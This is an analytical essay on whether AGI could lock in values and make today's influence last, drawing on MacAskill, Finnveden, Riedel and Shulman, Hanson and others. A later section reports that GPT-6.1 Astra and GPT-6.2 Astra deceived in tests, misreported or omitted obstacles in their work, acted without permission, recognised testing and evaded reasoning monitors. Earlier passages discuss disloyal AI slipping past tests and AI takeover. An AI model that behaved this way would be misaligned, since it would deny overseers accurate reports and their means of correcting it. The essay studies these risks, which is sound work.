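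A majority vote among several systems would remove drift that is effectively random. Suppose a new experience has a 10 per cent chance of corrupting any one system. If eleven systems drift independently, the chance that six or more are corrupted is about 1 in 3,400. But if the experience contains an argument that persuades either all of them or none, the vote leaves the chance at 10 per cent. This second case is the more serious one because copies of the same mind are likely to react alike.

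Such systematic failures require other measures. A less informed copy could question a more informed one and report it if it seems to have abandoned a rule the founders never wanted broken. If the copies still disagreed, the institution could choose a safe but inferior option and keep its systems away from the troublesome idea in future. At the extreme, it could halt progress in philosophy, or even in technology, so that it never had to apply its old values to new questions. Stability would then be easy to achieve, but many founders would refuse to give up that progress. If all serious reflection leads to similar values, only institutions that avoid it could keep different ones.

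Testing could miss a disloyal system that behaves well until it receives an input its testers were unable to produce, such as the two prime factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but practically impossible to find. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest supervising a system whenever it meets something unprecedented, and inspecting its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could develop AI that is transparent enough for this, though the science is still at an early stage.

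### What a dominant institution could prevent

Loyal AI systems with an exact record of their goals could still lose to an enemy or a natural disaster. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore imagine a "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic power, wants to keep it, and can produce any number of loyal AI systems.

Natural disasters pose a threat only if they strike everywhere at once. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated the existential risk from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilisation has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years, so an institution would have to be hardier than humanity is now to have better odds. An AI civilisation probably would be, because asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the sun and kills plants, and machines could run on nuclear power until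 the dust settled. Ord's estimate is equivalent to one in a million per year, which is the later decay rate in the two-rate model. For influence to decay that slowly, every human cause of change would have to be rarer than today's natural catastrophes.

People within the institution's territory could threaten it too. To prevent this, the institution could go as far as assigning an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting computing power similar to or greater than a human brain's cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year to watch one person around the clock. The price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and two decades at the slower rate would reduce the annual cost per person to about $2,400. Much less surveillance might be enough, as long as the institution stopped anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or leaving for uninhabited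 parts of space. The main uncertainty is cybersecurity, since centralised power may be especially vulnerable to hacking.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that an institution could prevent revolutions and still let people change the system by voting. Its founder might therefore preserve a procedure forever but have no influence on the laws it produces.

They consider the parts of the argument about preserving information and preventing disruption solid, and the part about getting AI systems to carry out stored values somewhat less certain. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they have no arguments that "knowably identify and exclude all possible sources of drift". They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve it through total stagnation. Stability for trillions of years would require space travel, and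 probably luck with alien civilisations and unforeseen physical events. Leaving aliens aside, they think a society could more likely than not be stable for a trillion years, and they consider a probability of at least 20 per cent fairly well supported.

### Values that last without enforcement

The institution described so far protects its values against people who may disagree with them. MacAskill's Forethought essay suggests that such disagreement might not arise, because preferences could be chosen in advance. He expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and he thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then design citizens who sincerely support him, and would not need mass surveillance.

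Values could also become fixed without a dictator if people design the beings that succeed them. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral views improve in the same way, a generation that designs its successors to share its morality could unintentionally end that improvement.

Living people may also be able to modify themselves. A religious believer could choose to become certain of a creed whatever the evidence, or a party member could choose permanent loyalty to the party. Some preferences would be self-sustaining. For example, someone who wants to obey a teacher, and wants to keep wanting this, has no reason to undo the change. Social pressure could spread the practice far beyond extremists. But it would affect the distant future only if the people who change themselves, or successors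 who share their values, hold power for a very long time.

Technological maturity, the point at which people have discovered every major technology, would remove another source of upheaval. Change might slow well before then as inventions became harder to find. MacAskill also thinks advanced AI would help those in power predict events and avoid the mistakes that led earlier rulers to lose control.

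Several powers could coexist stably if defence were much easier than attack (defence-dominance). Defence-dominance has never lasted on Earth, because new weapons overcame castles and later trenches, but MacAskill thinks that widespread space settlement could make it permanent. If nobody can conquer a settled star system, whoever receives it first can keep it indefinitely. Allocating star systems by finders keepers would favour the groups with the most power at the time of settlement, while auctioning them would favour the richest. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the galaxy and to every other galaxy within reach. Settlement might therefore begin soon after an explosion in AI capabilities.

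Countries that remained rivals on Earth could also make treaties permanent. Each would have to verify that the other's military and police AI systems would obey the treaty, which requires a far better understanding of such systems than anyone has today. An enforceable agreement would appeal to both sides because it could spare them the losses of a war.

Taking all this together, MacAskill's essay estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance here measures how widely the possible outcomes differ in value. Write V for the value of the long-run future and C for how this century goes. By a standard result in probability theory:

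Var(V) = E[Var(V | C)] + Var(E[V | C])

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that will remain, on average, at the end of the century. The second measures how much the expected value of the future depends on what happens before then, and MacAskill puts it at about a third of the total. For example, suppose the future will be either good or bad, and the chances are now equal. If uncertainty falls by a third, the chance of a good future will be about 79 per cent or 21 per cent by the end of the century, assuming those two results are equally likely. That would be a large change, though the future would still be far from settled.

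He does not derive the figure from a model, so it reflects his judgment and is not further evidence. He attributes most of the fall to events other than human extinction or AI takeover. One reason is that other beings might replace humanity. He thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that another species would rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived, and about 50 per cent likely that aliens would eventually settle this part of space if nothing on Earth did. If both chances were 50 per cent, the region would have a one-in-four chance of staying empty. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives there. Judging that it would be better for humans to live there requires comparing the long-run value of two civilisations, which sceptics about lasting influence often regard as hopeless.

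### From feasible to likely

People may never build stable institutions, even if they can. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that perhaps almost nobody would create an institution whose goal they could not later change. But they offer a general reason to expect stability eventually. A society with a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year will almost certainly enter one if it lasts long enough. At 0.1 per cent a year, the probability is 63 per cent over a thousand years (1 − 0.999^1000) and more than 99.99 per cent over ten thousand.

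The annual chance that society enters a stable state need not stay fixed, though. Suppose it starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every century, because each generation gets better at preventing anyone from seizing permanent control. The probability that society ever enters a stable state is then only about 18 per cent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that a world in which such states had become permanently unlikely would itself have stabilised, at least minimally. That is true on their definition of lock-in, but this kind of stability wouldn't preserve most earlier influence, because people could go on repealing laws and changing their values as often as before.

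Stable states also have to be hard to leave. If societies leave them at the same rate as they enter them, they will spend only half their time in such states, and earlier influence may disappear whenever they leave. A fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state makes eventual stability plausible, but most of the effects of what people do today may have faded by then. This is the argument's greatest weakness as support for the bottleneck. If the chance is 0.1 per cent a year, an effect that fades at 1 per cent a year has only about a one-in-eleven chance of lasting until society enters a stable state, and an effect that fades at 10 per cent a year has about a 1 per cent chance.

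Decay therefore has to slow soon after the transition, and powerful people might want it to for several reasons. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that AGI could speed up the inventions and social changes that lead to wars and shifts of power. Human leaders might live through what would once have been centuries of turmoil, and would have to make society much more stable just to keep their positions and stay alive. Once they had set up central enforcement of treaties and regular vetting of AI systems, making the arrangement last much longer might take little extra effort. They could also start with a few decades of security and use that time to prepare for a longer period.

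Wealth would make stability easier to afford. Getting rival powers to agree is probably harder than covering the cost, although AI systems built to enforce a compromise might make agreement easier. MacAskill adds in his Forethought essay that rulers who expected to live indefinitely would have selfish reasons to care about the distant future.

He also cites historical cases of rulers trying to entrench their values. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. These cases are good evidence that rulers often try to entrench their values, but weaker evidence that they succeed, because Mary's policy barely outlived her and it is easier to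 destroy a sect permanently than to make everyone else keep a faith.

### Competition and alien civilisations

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued in a series of essays that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), he named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case. His discussion of it had been thin, and its main technical support was a set of informal notes, *Value lock-in notes* (2021), by Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and lock-in*. That longer paper fills part of the gap, but it covers competition, Karnofsky's main worry, less fully.

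He thought technology could greatly reduce most sources of change, including ageing, natural events and governments' inability to monitor everything in their territory. Even the wish to improve society might fade as improvements became harder to find. But competition between societies could persist however well each government controlled its own people, because advanced governments could still attack and threaten one another. One persistent source of change is enough to keep the decay rate up.

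Karnofsky gave three reasons why competition might nevertheless end. A lead of a few months in developing AI that automates research could amount to several centuries of technological advantage, and leave one power in control of the Earth. The major powers might foresee this and agree to divide up the galaxy. Or space settlements might be easier to defend than to attack. Any one of these could be enough, so the reply is stronger than any single possibility. But nobody knows whether defence would have the advantage in space, and the three possibilities aren't fully independent, since a treaty is much easier to keep if attacking is difficult.

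If competition does continue, the distant future could still be predictable. Karnofsky describes a galaxy in which the most ambitious, productive and aggressive digital beings have crowded out the rest and do little except pursue resources. But if competition selects the same kind of being whatever people did beforehand, their laws and values would have no more lasting effect than in an unpredictable world. People today could have lasting influence only by affecting whether unrestrained competition comes about.

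Karnofsky therefore thinks preventing both lock-in and runaway competition may be the most important achievement of the century. The result would be what he calls "true dynamism", in which the future is unpredictable. He also thinks the century would matter greatly even without lock-in, because it would be the last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. But that would not show that the effects of shaping the change would persist.

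In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) objects that immortality is not enough to keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values change. Software can be copied forever, but it too changes and "consistently rots". He adds that immortality does not lead to domination, because immortal beings could go on competing, as bacteria do.

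Besides immortality, *AGI and lock-in* relies on resets and supervision to prevent the changes that firms undergo. Hanson's software example is harder to dismiss. A program often stops working because the machines and programs around it change, even though its own code stays the same. A perfectly preserved goal might likewise become hard to apply in a changed world. A stored mind could still apply the goal if it learned about the new world, but that learning might make its values drift. Hanson's objection therefore bears on the step that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider least certain.

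Hanson also doubts that one power will take over the world. He thinks this would require "foom", in which a single AI system very quickly becomes far more capable than everyone else, and he has long considered that unlikely. MacAskill's later essay relies less on this scenario. Its possible routes include a stable balance of power and treaties, and MacAskill argues that under very rapid growth even a small lead by a country or alliance could become decisive. His argument therefore doesn't depend on a single scenario, but the routes that leave several powers in place still require defence-dominance or reliable treaties, and nobody has shown that either is achievable.

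Hanson thinks that even a power that ruled the Earth would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. *AGI and lock-in* accepts this limit, since aliens might be stronger than any institution from Earth. The limit hardly affects the two-rate model, because an effect that fades at a rate of one in a million a year will almost certainly have vanished long before then. It matters more to people whose case for longtermism depends on trillions of years.

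Hanson fears that the central powers needed to restrain competition, or to give humanity time for moral reflection, could themselves lock in values. He expects competition to make values more alike in the long run anyway, but thinks strong central regulators would do so much faster. If he is right, attempts to prevent one kind of lock-in make another more likely.

### Evidence from current AI systems

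No experiment can test whether an institution would last a million years, but researchers can look for early signs that AI makes beliefs harder to change. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies one way this might happen without anyone intending it. Chatbots learn opinions from people and repeat them to users, and later versions learn from what those users write. If people mistake the chatbot's answers for independent evidence, they count their own opinions twice and become overconfident.

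They formalised this in a model with one AI system and N − 1 people, who all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and also hears the AI's estimate, which combines everyone's current beliefs. The AI trusts each person to a degree λ1, and each person trusts the AI to a degree λ2, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own belief. The group settles on a false answer with certainty if:

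(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 > 1

In Qiu and colleagues' model, a group of people and an AI can remain permanently wrong if they trust each other enough. Otherwise, the group eventually finds the truth. With 100 people and one AI, trust slightly above 0.1 in both directions is enough for permanent error. This low threshold depends on the AI's trust in each person staying the same as the group grows. If the AI instead averages the 100 people's beliefs, giving each a weight of 0.01, error becomes permanent only when people trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that trust tends to fall as groups get larger.

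They also used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people and an authority they trusted. The simulated people began with differing opinions on topics from a Reddit debate forum, such as whether population decline is good for the young. In each round they consulted the authority, which had seen all their opinions, and then revised their own. Opinions converged on every topic and ended near one extreme or the other. The result held across eight runs. But the simulated people were told how far to trust the authority and received no new outside evidence, so the simulation left out much of what might have stopped them from converging.

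To study real behaviour, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages, focusing on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. This diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users.

The results were more consistent at the dates when a new version replaced an old one. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three dates the study could examine. A further analysis followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for differences between individual users. All six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07). The study describes the evidence as preliminary,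 and the cause of the drops is unknown. A narrower range of topics in chatbot conversations also does not show that values have become fixed, since people may use a chatbot for fewer purposes without changing what they believe. The study makes an unplanned feedback loop plausible but does not estimate how long the loop's effects would last.

More direct evidence comes from attempts to make AI systems do what their developers intend. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest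 AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company confirmed the decision.

The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, found it difficult to balance persistence against staying within permitted limits. A lasting institution would face a larger version of this problem, since it needs systems that overcome obstacles for it without ever breaking or getting around its rules.

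OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The problems persisted. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), rates the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The last two findings matter for the scenario in *AGI and lock-in*, where an institution checks AI systems' loyalty by running tests they can't distinguish from reality and by inspecting how they think.

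These models are evidence about what a company can do within months under commercial pressure. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an institution with no rivals and as much time as it needs, so a failure in 2026 is only weak evidence about whether such an institution could eventually succeed. It is stronger evidence about whether alignment will be ready when the transition begins. If alignment isn't ready, decay may not slow until long after the transition has started, or it may slow under AI systems whose aims nobody chose.

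## How an action taken now could reach the conditions at arrival

Actions taken now can affect five conditions at arrival: whether AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, which state or company leads, which laws and institutions are in force, who holds wealth, and which values developers have written into their models' specifications and training text. An action affects one of these conditions through a series of steps, and its influence ends if any step fails. MacAskill suggests dozens of actions in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), but warns that nobody has vetted them closely and that many may be misguided or even harmful.

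### Which state or company leads

Export controls on chips are meant to keep a rival country behind until transformative AI arrives. A government stops its companies from selling advanced chips to the rival, which then has less computing power, so its developers train weaker models. But smugglers may get the chips through, the rival may learn to make its own, or a later government may drop the controls in return for a trade deal. Spies could also steal a finished model, which would give the rival the model without the chips needed to train it. Forethought therefore recommends strong information security as well.

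Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have essential or nearly essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips, and rivals can't build replacements quickly. MacAskill expects chips to become the bottleneck early in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. This would give those countries substantial bargaining power. If Germany or Japan built factories for the most advanced chips now, the factories would still be there after a change of government, since they are harder to undo than export controls. They would matter less if the leading country had already stockpiled enough chips, or if better software made chips less scarce.

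A larger lead would allow the leading country to slow down at a dangerous moment without being overtaken, but it would also make it easier for one group to take control of everything. MacAskill prefers a lead shared by several democracies, a fully global project, or a leading country in which several companies hold power and strong safeguards prevent a takeover. An export control can therefore work as planned and still have a bad result if the country it helps has no such safeguards.

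### What AI systems aim at, and for whom

A new alignment technique has to work, the leading developer has to adopt it, and it has to keep working on much more capable systems. The developer also has to keep using it when competitors are close behind. The technique will be useless if a company that never adopted it takes the lead, or if developers switch to a kind of training it was not designed for.

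Even if the technique works, someone has to decide whom the systems obey. MacAskill argues that the obvious default is to give final authority to the governing board of whichever project builds superintelligence, including the power to change any written constitution the systems follow. If those systems soon did almost all the work in the economy, the board could become something like a world government. A rule adopted in 2026 about who appoints a company's directors might then matter a great deal, provided that the company is leading in AI, the rule still applies and the directors actually control the systems.

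In the comments on *On Owning Galaxies*, an essay about property after superintelligence, readers debated whether a chief executive could secretly make a company's AI loyal to himself. The blogger Scott Alexander thought this would be very hard, because the executive would have to replace the alignment staff with highly competent people willing to betray everyone else, then spend months altering every important model without anyone telling the government. One reader answered that Stalin had gained control of the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people. Another asked whether a whole company might put its own interests above everyone else's. This objection is stronger, because the executive would not need to deceive his colleagues.

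Some work on AI systems' values could matter even if people lose control of the systems. If the systems cared somewhat about humanity, they might take over without violence, leave people a flourishing society on Earth and keep the resources outside the solar system for themselves. Research on such values could therefore help even if some other safety measures fail, provided the values last through later training.

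### Which laws and institutions are in force

SB 315, which Illinois enacted in July 2026, requires large developers of frontier AI (the most capable systems) to have annual independent audits from 2028. The law can affect the transition only if it is still in force then, applies to whoever leads AI development, and produces findings in time for someone to act on them.

The audits will come too late if transformative AI arrives before 2028. If its chance of arriving is a constant 2 per cent a year from July 2026, the probability of this is about 3 per cent. At 20 per cent a year, it is about 28 per cent. The law must also still be in force when transformative AI arrives. The state legislature could repeal it, a court could strike it down, or Congress could override it with a federal law. If the combined risk of these is 10 per cent a year, the law has a 69 per cent chance of being in force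 at the start of 2030, 41 per cent at the start of 2035 and 8 per cent at the start of 2050.

Illinois can't send auditors to a Chinese laboratory that sells nothing in the state. American states also generally can't regulate the federal government, so the law would probably not cover a national AI project. The law is most likely to bind the leading developers if they are still private American companies.

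Even then it might not matter much. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, MacAskill considered what would happen if AI produced a century of technological progress in a decade while institutions worked at their usual speed. If the century after 1925 had been compressed into a decade, the United States would have had three months between starting the Manhattan Project and bombing Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted little more than a day. An annual audit in such a decade would cover as much technological change as an audit every ten years would today. Auditors could use AI to work faster, but MacAskill expects governments to adopt it more slowly than companies.

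The law may have more influence through what it leaves behind. By the time the transition begins, it may have produced experienced auditors, agreed methods and companies used to letting outsiders in. If Congress replaced the Illinois audits with national ones modelled on them, the Illinois law's influence would grow even though it was no longer in force. But if Congress would have required audits without the Illinois law, the federal law would be one of Tarsney's positive nullifying events.

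Temporary arrangements can also shape the permanent ones that follow. Governments set up Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, under interim agreements. They began negotiating definitive agreements after five years, and these took effect four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. He suggests that major new laws should likewise lapse unless legislators renew them, perhaps after 20 years or after AI systems have performed a set amount of computation. This would keep a hasty decision on AI rights or space resources from becoming permanent, as long as those in power let the law expire.

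### The American founders

In the Forethought essay's example of the American founders, their values steer the far future only if all of the following hold:

1. The constitution made a difference, so that liberal values would have been weaker in America without it.
2. Those values survive in American institutions until the transition, in recognisable form.
3. The United States, or an alliance that shares its values, leads when superintelligence arrives.
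4. The leading AI systems reliably do what their developers intend.
5. The people who control those systems accept constitutional limits on their own power.
6. They give AI the task of upholding liberal values, and not simply of obeying the government of the day.
7. The resulting institutions govern the world, or at least a stable part of it.
8. The institutions last, and their interpretation of liberal values stays close enough to the founders' that the founders would have preferred the result.

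If each condition has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all eight hold is about 17 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the chance that all eight hold is about 0.4 per cent. Both figures are consistent with MacAskill's claim, which is only that the outcome is possible.

It also matters which values survive. The original constitution protected slavery, and later generations amended it and extended rights to people it had excluded. An AI that consulted perfect copies of Madison and Hamilton would enforce values that most Americans have since rejected. If it instead enforced today's constitution, it would preserve much of what later generations added, so less of the result would be due to the founders. Thomas Jefferson did not want such lasting influence at all. He wrote to Madison that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years,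 and that enforcing one for longer is "an act of force and not of right".

The last condition may be easier to meet than it looks if each period of security leads to a longer one, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a government has a 10 per cent risk of losing power in its first ten years and a 5 per cent risk in the next twenty, with each later period twice as long and half as risky as the one before. Its chance of never losing power is about 81 per cent. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent in every period, the government would eventually lose power. Institutions in place when the transition begins may therefore need to last only long enough to become more secure.

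The founders are a favourable case that MacAskill could pick with hindsight. An estimate of how much influence institution-builders usually have would also need to include the many people who wrote constitutions for countries that have since collapsed or have little prospect of leading in AI. People building institutions today do have an advantage over the founders, because they can reasonably guess which countries might lead in AI.

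### Who holds wealth

Money might carry influence to the transition in fewer steps than a constitution would, because its owner only has to keep it. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024) argues that wealth held beforehand would buy more power after the transition than it does now. Rich people often struggle to turn money into results today, because exceptional workers are rare and hard for outsiders to judge, and many care more about a mission than pay. A talented newcomer can therefore beat a much richer rival. But if AI does all human work better and more cheaply, anyone with enough money can run thousands of copies of the best AI worker, and the newcomer loses that advantage.

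The essay also predicts that states will have less reason to look after their citizens. Since the industrial revolution, a strong state has needed educated workers and a prosperous middle class, and those people could strike or withhold their support. A state that runs on AI needs neither their work nor their consent. L Rudolf L later added that this loss of bargaining power was the essay's main point, and that many readers had wrongly taken it to be mostly about inequality between people.

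*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell, explains why inherited wealth might stop eroding. Until now, labour and capital have mostly depended on each other. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulate more capital, their returns fall and wages rise. Once robots can use the hammers, this correction stops. The share of national income that goes to owners of capital, historically 20 to 40 per cent in developed countries, could then approach 100 per cent.

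People save at different rates, so their shares of total wealth won't stay as they were at the transition. Over long periods, small differences in saving rates matter more than a large head start. Someone who begins with a hundredth of another person's fortune, but whose wealth grows one percentage point a year faster, will catch up in about 460 years. Trammell therefore expects nearly all wealth to end up with those who start rich and save the most. He also expects more people to set up trusts that prevent their heirs from spending the money. If they do, the terms of a trust could affect the far future more than its initial size.

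History gives some reason to doubt that owning capital preserves control. The blogger Beren (2024) points out in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that before the industrial revolution landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet they lost their dominance within one or two centuries. The value of factories and railways grew far faster than that of farmland, and much of the growth went to new firms in which landowners held no shares. If newcomers take 1 per cent of the old owners' share of all wealth in each round of growth, the old owners keep 37 per cent of their original share after a hundred rounds, but if newcomers take half each time, the old owners keep only 3 per cent after five. Owners may also lose control long before they lose their property, because managers know much more about a business than its shareholders do, and AI managers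 would know more still.

Trammell thinks this kind of turnover will end when the entrepreneurs are machines that someone owns. Beren assumes that independent AI agents will earn and keep their own money. Their disagreement therefore depends largely on whether AI systems can own property, which legislators may decide before the transition. MacAskill notes that corporations already have legal rights, and that there may soon be economic reasons to give AI agents similar ones. A law on AI ownership could determine how much existing human fortunes are worth later.

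*On Owning Galaxies* challenges the assumption that property rights would survive. They depend on someone's power to enforce them, and a superintelligent AI with other aims would have no reason to respect entries in a government database. An AI that cared about humanity would have no obvious reason to keep whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived. Scott Alexander replied that companies are instead trying to build an AI that serves its users and obeys the law as a good employee would. His reply depends on alignment succeeding, in which case money may survive simply because nobody has time to replace it during the transition.

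Governments could also tax the fortunes away. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, Alexander considers this fairly likely, since voters who tolerate rich entrepreneurs today may be less generous to immortal, unemployed plutocrats. But capital can move abroad, and fast growth makes moving easier. Trammell calculates that if investors put all their new money in the country with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much capital as its neighbour in around a decade at 5 per cent interest, and within a year at 100 per cent. An effective tax would probably need an international agreement.

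Owners could lose their wealth without a tax or a revolution. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a forum post, describes how a few powerful people could make laws and finance so complicated that everyone else's claims legally became worthless. In a later post, Astral Codex Ten describes capture by oligarchs as "a tiny shoreline of possibilities" between human extinction and abundance for all. If that is right, wealth held before the transition will have lasting influence in only a small share of futures, though its influence in those may be large.

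### Which values developers write down

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and Anthropic has written a constitution for its Claude models. These texts have no effect until developers train a model on them. In one common method, people or AI systems judge whether a model's answers follow the text, and training makes the preferred answers more likely. A value in the text therefore has to affect those judgments, change the model's behaviour, and keep guiding it in untested situations.

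Each new model has to go through this process again. If developers revise a text four times a year, and each revision has a 5 per cent chance of removing a particular principle, that principle has a 36 per cent chance of lasting five years. If AI speeds up AI development, revisions may become more frequent just before the transition, so a principle could disappear sooner than its past record suggests. Anthropic wrote in the January 2026 version of its constitution that it expected to change the document in important ways.

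Keeping a specification's wording does not guarantee the behaviour it describes. Under the Model Spec, models should be honest with users, yet in OpenAI's tests GPT-6.2 Astra was less open about known obstacles than GPT-6 Astra. This single comparison shows that a successor can become worse in a respect the text covers, but it doesn't give a rate at which values are lost.

Alexander thinks today's rules could carry over to superintelligence, because developers may have too little time to invent a different approach. A critic in the same discussion answered that OpenAI wrote its rules for chatbots. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids models to pursue self-preservation or accumulate computing power for themselves, but the company also wants AI systems that carry out long research projects on their own, and it may not train those systems on the Model Spec. Anthropic's January constitution applies only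 to its general-access Claude models, which excludes some specialised ones. If these documents don't cover the systems that design their successors, the values they set out may never reach the transition, however well ordinary chatbots follow those values.

Commercial pressure affects which values companies write down for their AI systems. MacAskill would like these systems to be uncertain about morality and to want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, but he expects companies to prefer models that give predictable, uncontroversial answers.

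Public writing is a less direct route. An author publishes an argument, developers include it in their training data, and models become slightly more sympathetic to it. One text can reach several companies, so the author doesn't have to guess which one will lead. But if a campaign produced a million words, they would make up only one ten-millionth of a ten-trillion-word training set. Developers could also filter those words out or override their effect in later training.

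### Narrow and broad actions

Narrow actions target AI directly, for example through its developers, its hardware or the rules that govern it. Broad actions aim at more general changes, such as better institutions or different public values, which may later affect AI. Narrow actions usually need fewer steps to reach the conditions at arrival.

One of the narrowest actions is a letter from the White House. Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten that it could politely ask AI companies to have their models defer to the US government when the government and the company conflict. He thinks this would be easy to get now and might have "cosmic ramifications later on". For the letter to work, the companies would have to agree, training would have to make the models comply, and the rule would have to last until the transition. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of success, the letter would have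 a 51 per cent chance of working.

Voting reform is a broad action. Most democracies use voting methods that represent voters poorly, and MacAskill notes that major institutions have hardly adopted the better ones researchers have proposed. To affect the transition, a campaign would have to win the reform, the reform would have to last, and it would have to bring different people to power. They would need to hold office at the right time, in a country that matters for AI, make a different decision about AI, and see it carried out. If each of these seven steps had an 80 per cent chance of success, the campaign would have a 21 per cent chance of working.

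Broad actions can make up for this by having several routes. If people come to care more about future generations, they may vote differently, make different decisions inside AI companies, and write different training text. If three independent routes each had a 21 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 51 per cent, the same as for the letter. These routes share at least their first step, a change in public values, which lowers the figure to about 48 per cent.

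Narrow actions also tend to rely on more specific predictions. The letter will achieve nothing if developers stop using written specifications, while better voting methods could improve decisions about technologies nobody has thought of yet. The right balance between narrow and broad actions depends partly on how much time is left, because broad changes usually take longer.

A few broad actions could affect the conditions at arrival in very few steps. For example, averting a nuclear war would change almost every one of those conditions, even though it involves no direct work on AI. Such a war could destroy democracies and chip factories within days, and MacAskill thinks the survivors would also be less trusting and less open-minded about morality.

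## Whether the transition would erase earlier influence

How much of today's influence survives the transition depends partly on what the far future is like. *AGI and lock-in* distinguishes five pictures of it:

- Humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years.
- Darwinian pressure will spread intelligent life among the stars and shape it to do little except reproduce.
- Moral reflection will reliably lead intelligent life to one particular goal, such as making all creatures as happy as possible.
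- The choices of intelligent beings will always be too uncertain for anyone to predict the next thousand years.
- Societies can keep many of their features stable for millions of years, in many different forms, and early events settle which form they take.

Early actions can have the most influence in the last picture. If Darwinian pressure or moral reflection decides the outcome, history ends up in the same place whatever people do now, and an action can change only how soon it gets there and what happens on the way. Extinction may remove only part of an action's influence. If an effect would otherwise fade at a rate of one in a million a year, 63 per cent of its total influence falls within the first million years, so extinction at the end of that period would remove only the other 37 per cent. Early actions can also have influence if the future is permanently unpredictable. Nobody could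 have predicted the values of Tarsney's randomly drifting society, but a single push still raised their expected level at every later time.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue only that AGI would make contingent stability feasible. They think permanent unpredictability is unlikely, but grant that people could reasonably argue for any of the first three outcomes. Even if they are right about stability, the early events that matter may all happen during the transition. Suppose the long-run future depends on which of two companies finishes training a model first in 2035. A law passed in 2026 might not affect which company does, in which case the law would have no lasting influence, however stable the world became afterwards.

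Upheaval, selection for new values, AI takeover and moral convergence could each bring the surviving share close to zero.

### Upheaval

The transition might change so much at once that earlier differences stop mattering. One way to put a number on this is to treat the transition as ordinary change at high speed. If it contains as much change as N normal years, and an effect normally fades at a yearly rate h1, the surviving share is:

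q = e^(−h1·N)

If AI compresses a century of change into a decade, N is 100. An effect that fades at 1 per cent a year then keeps 37 per cent of its strength through the transition, while one that fades at 10 per cent keeps about one part in 22,000. The transition would have to contain about 920 years' worth of change to reduce the slower-fading effect to its break-even share of one in ten thousand. About 115 years' worth would reduce the faster-fading effect to its break-even share of one in a hundred thousand. A constitutional right could therefore survive a transition that removes almost all the effect of a press campaign.

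The formula assumes that the transition brings more of the usual kind of change. The transition might instead remove the conditions that gave a law or custom its effect. A legal limit on working hours would do nothing in an economy where only machines work, even if nobody repealed it. But such an upheaval erases influence unevenly. Rules about who may own property, command soldiers or appoint judges would still apply to somebody. People may even rely on such rules more during an upheaval, because they have little else to agree on.

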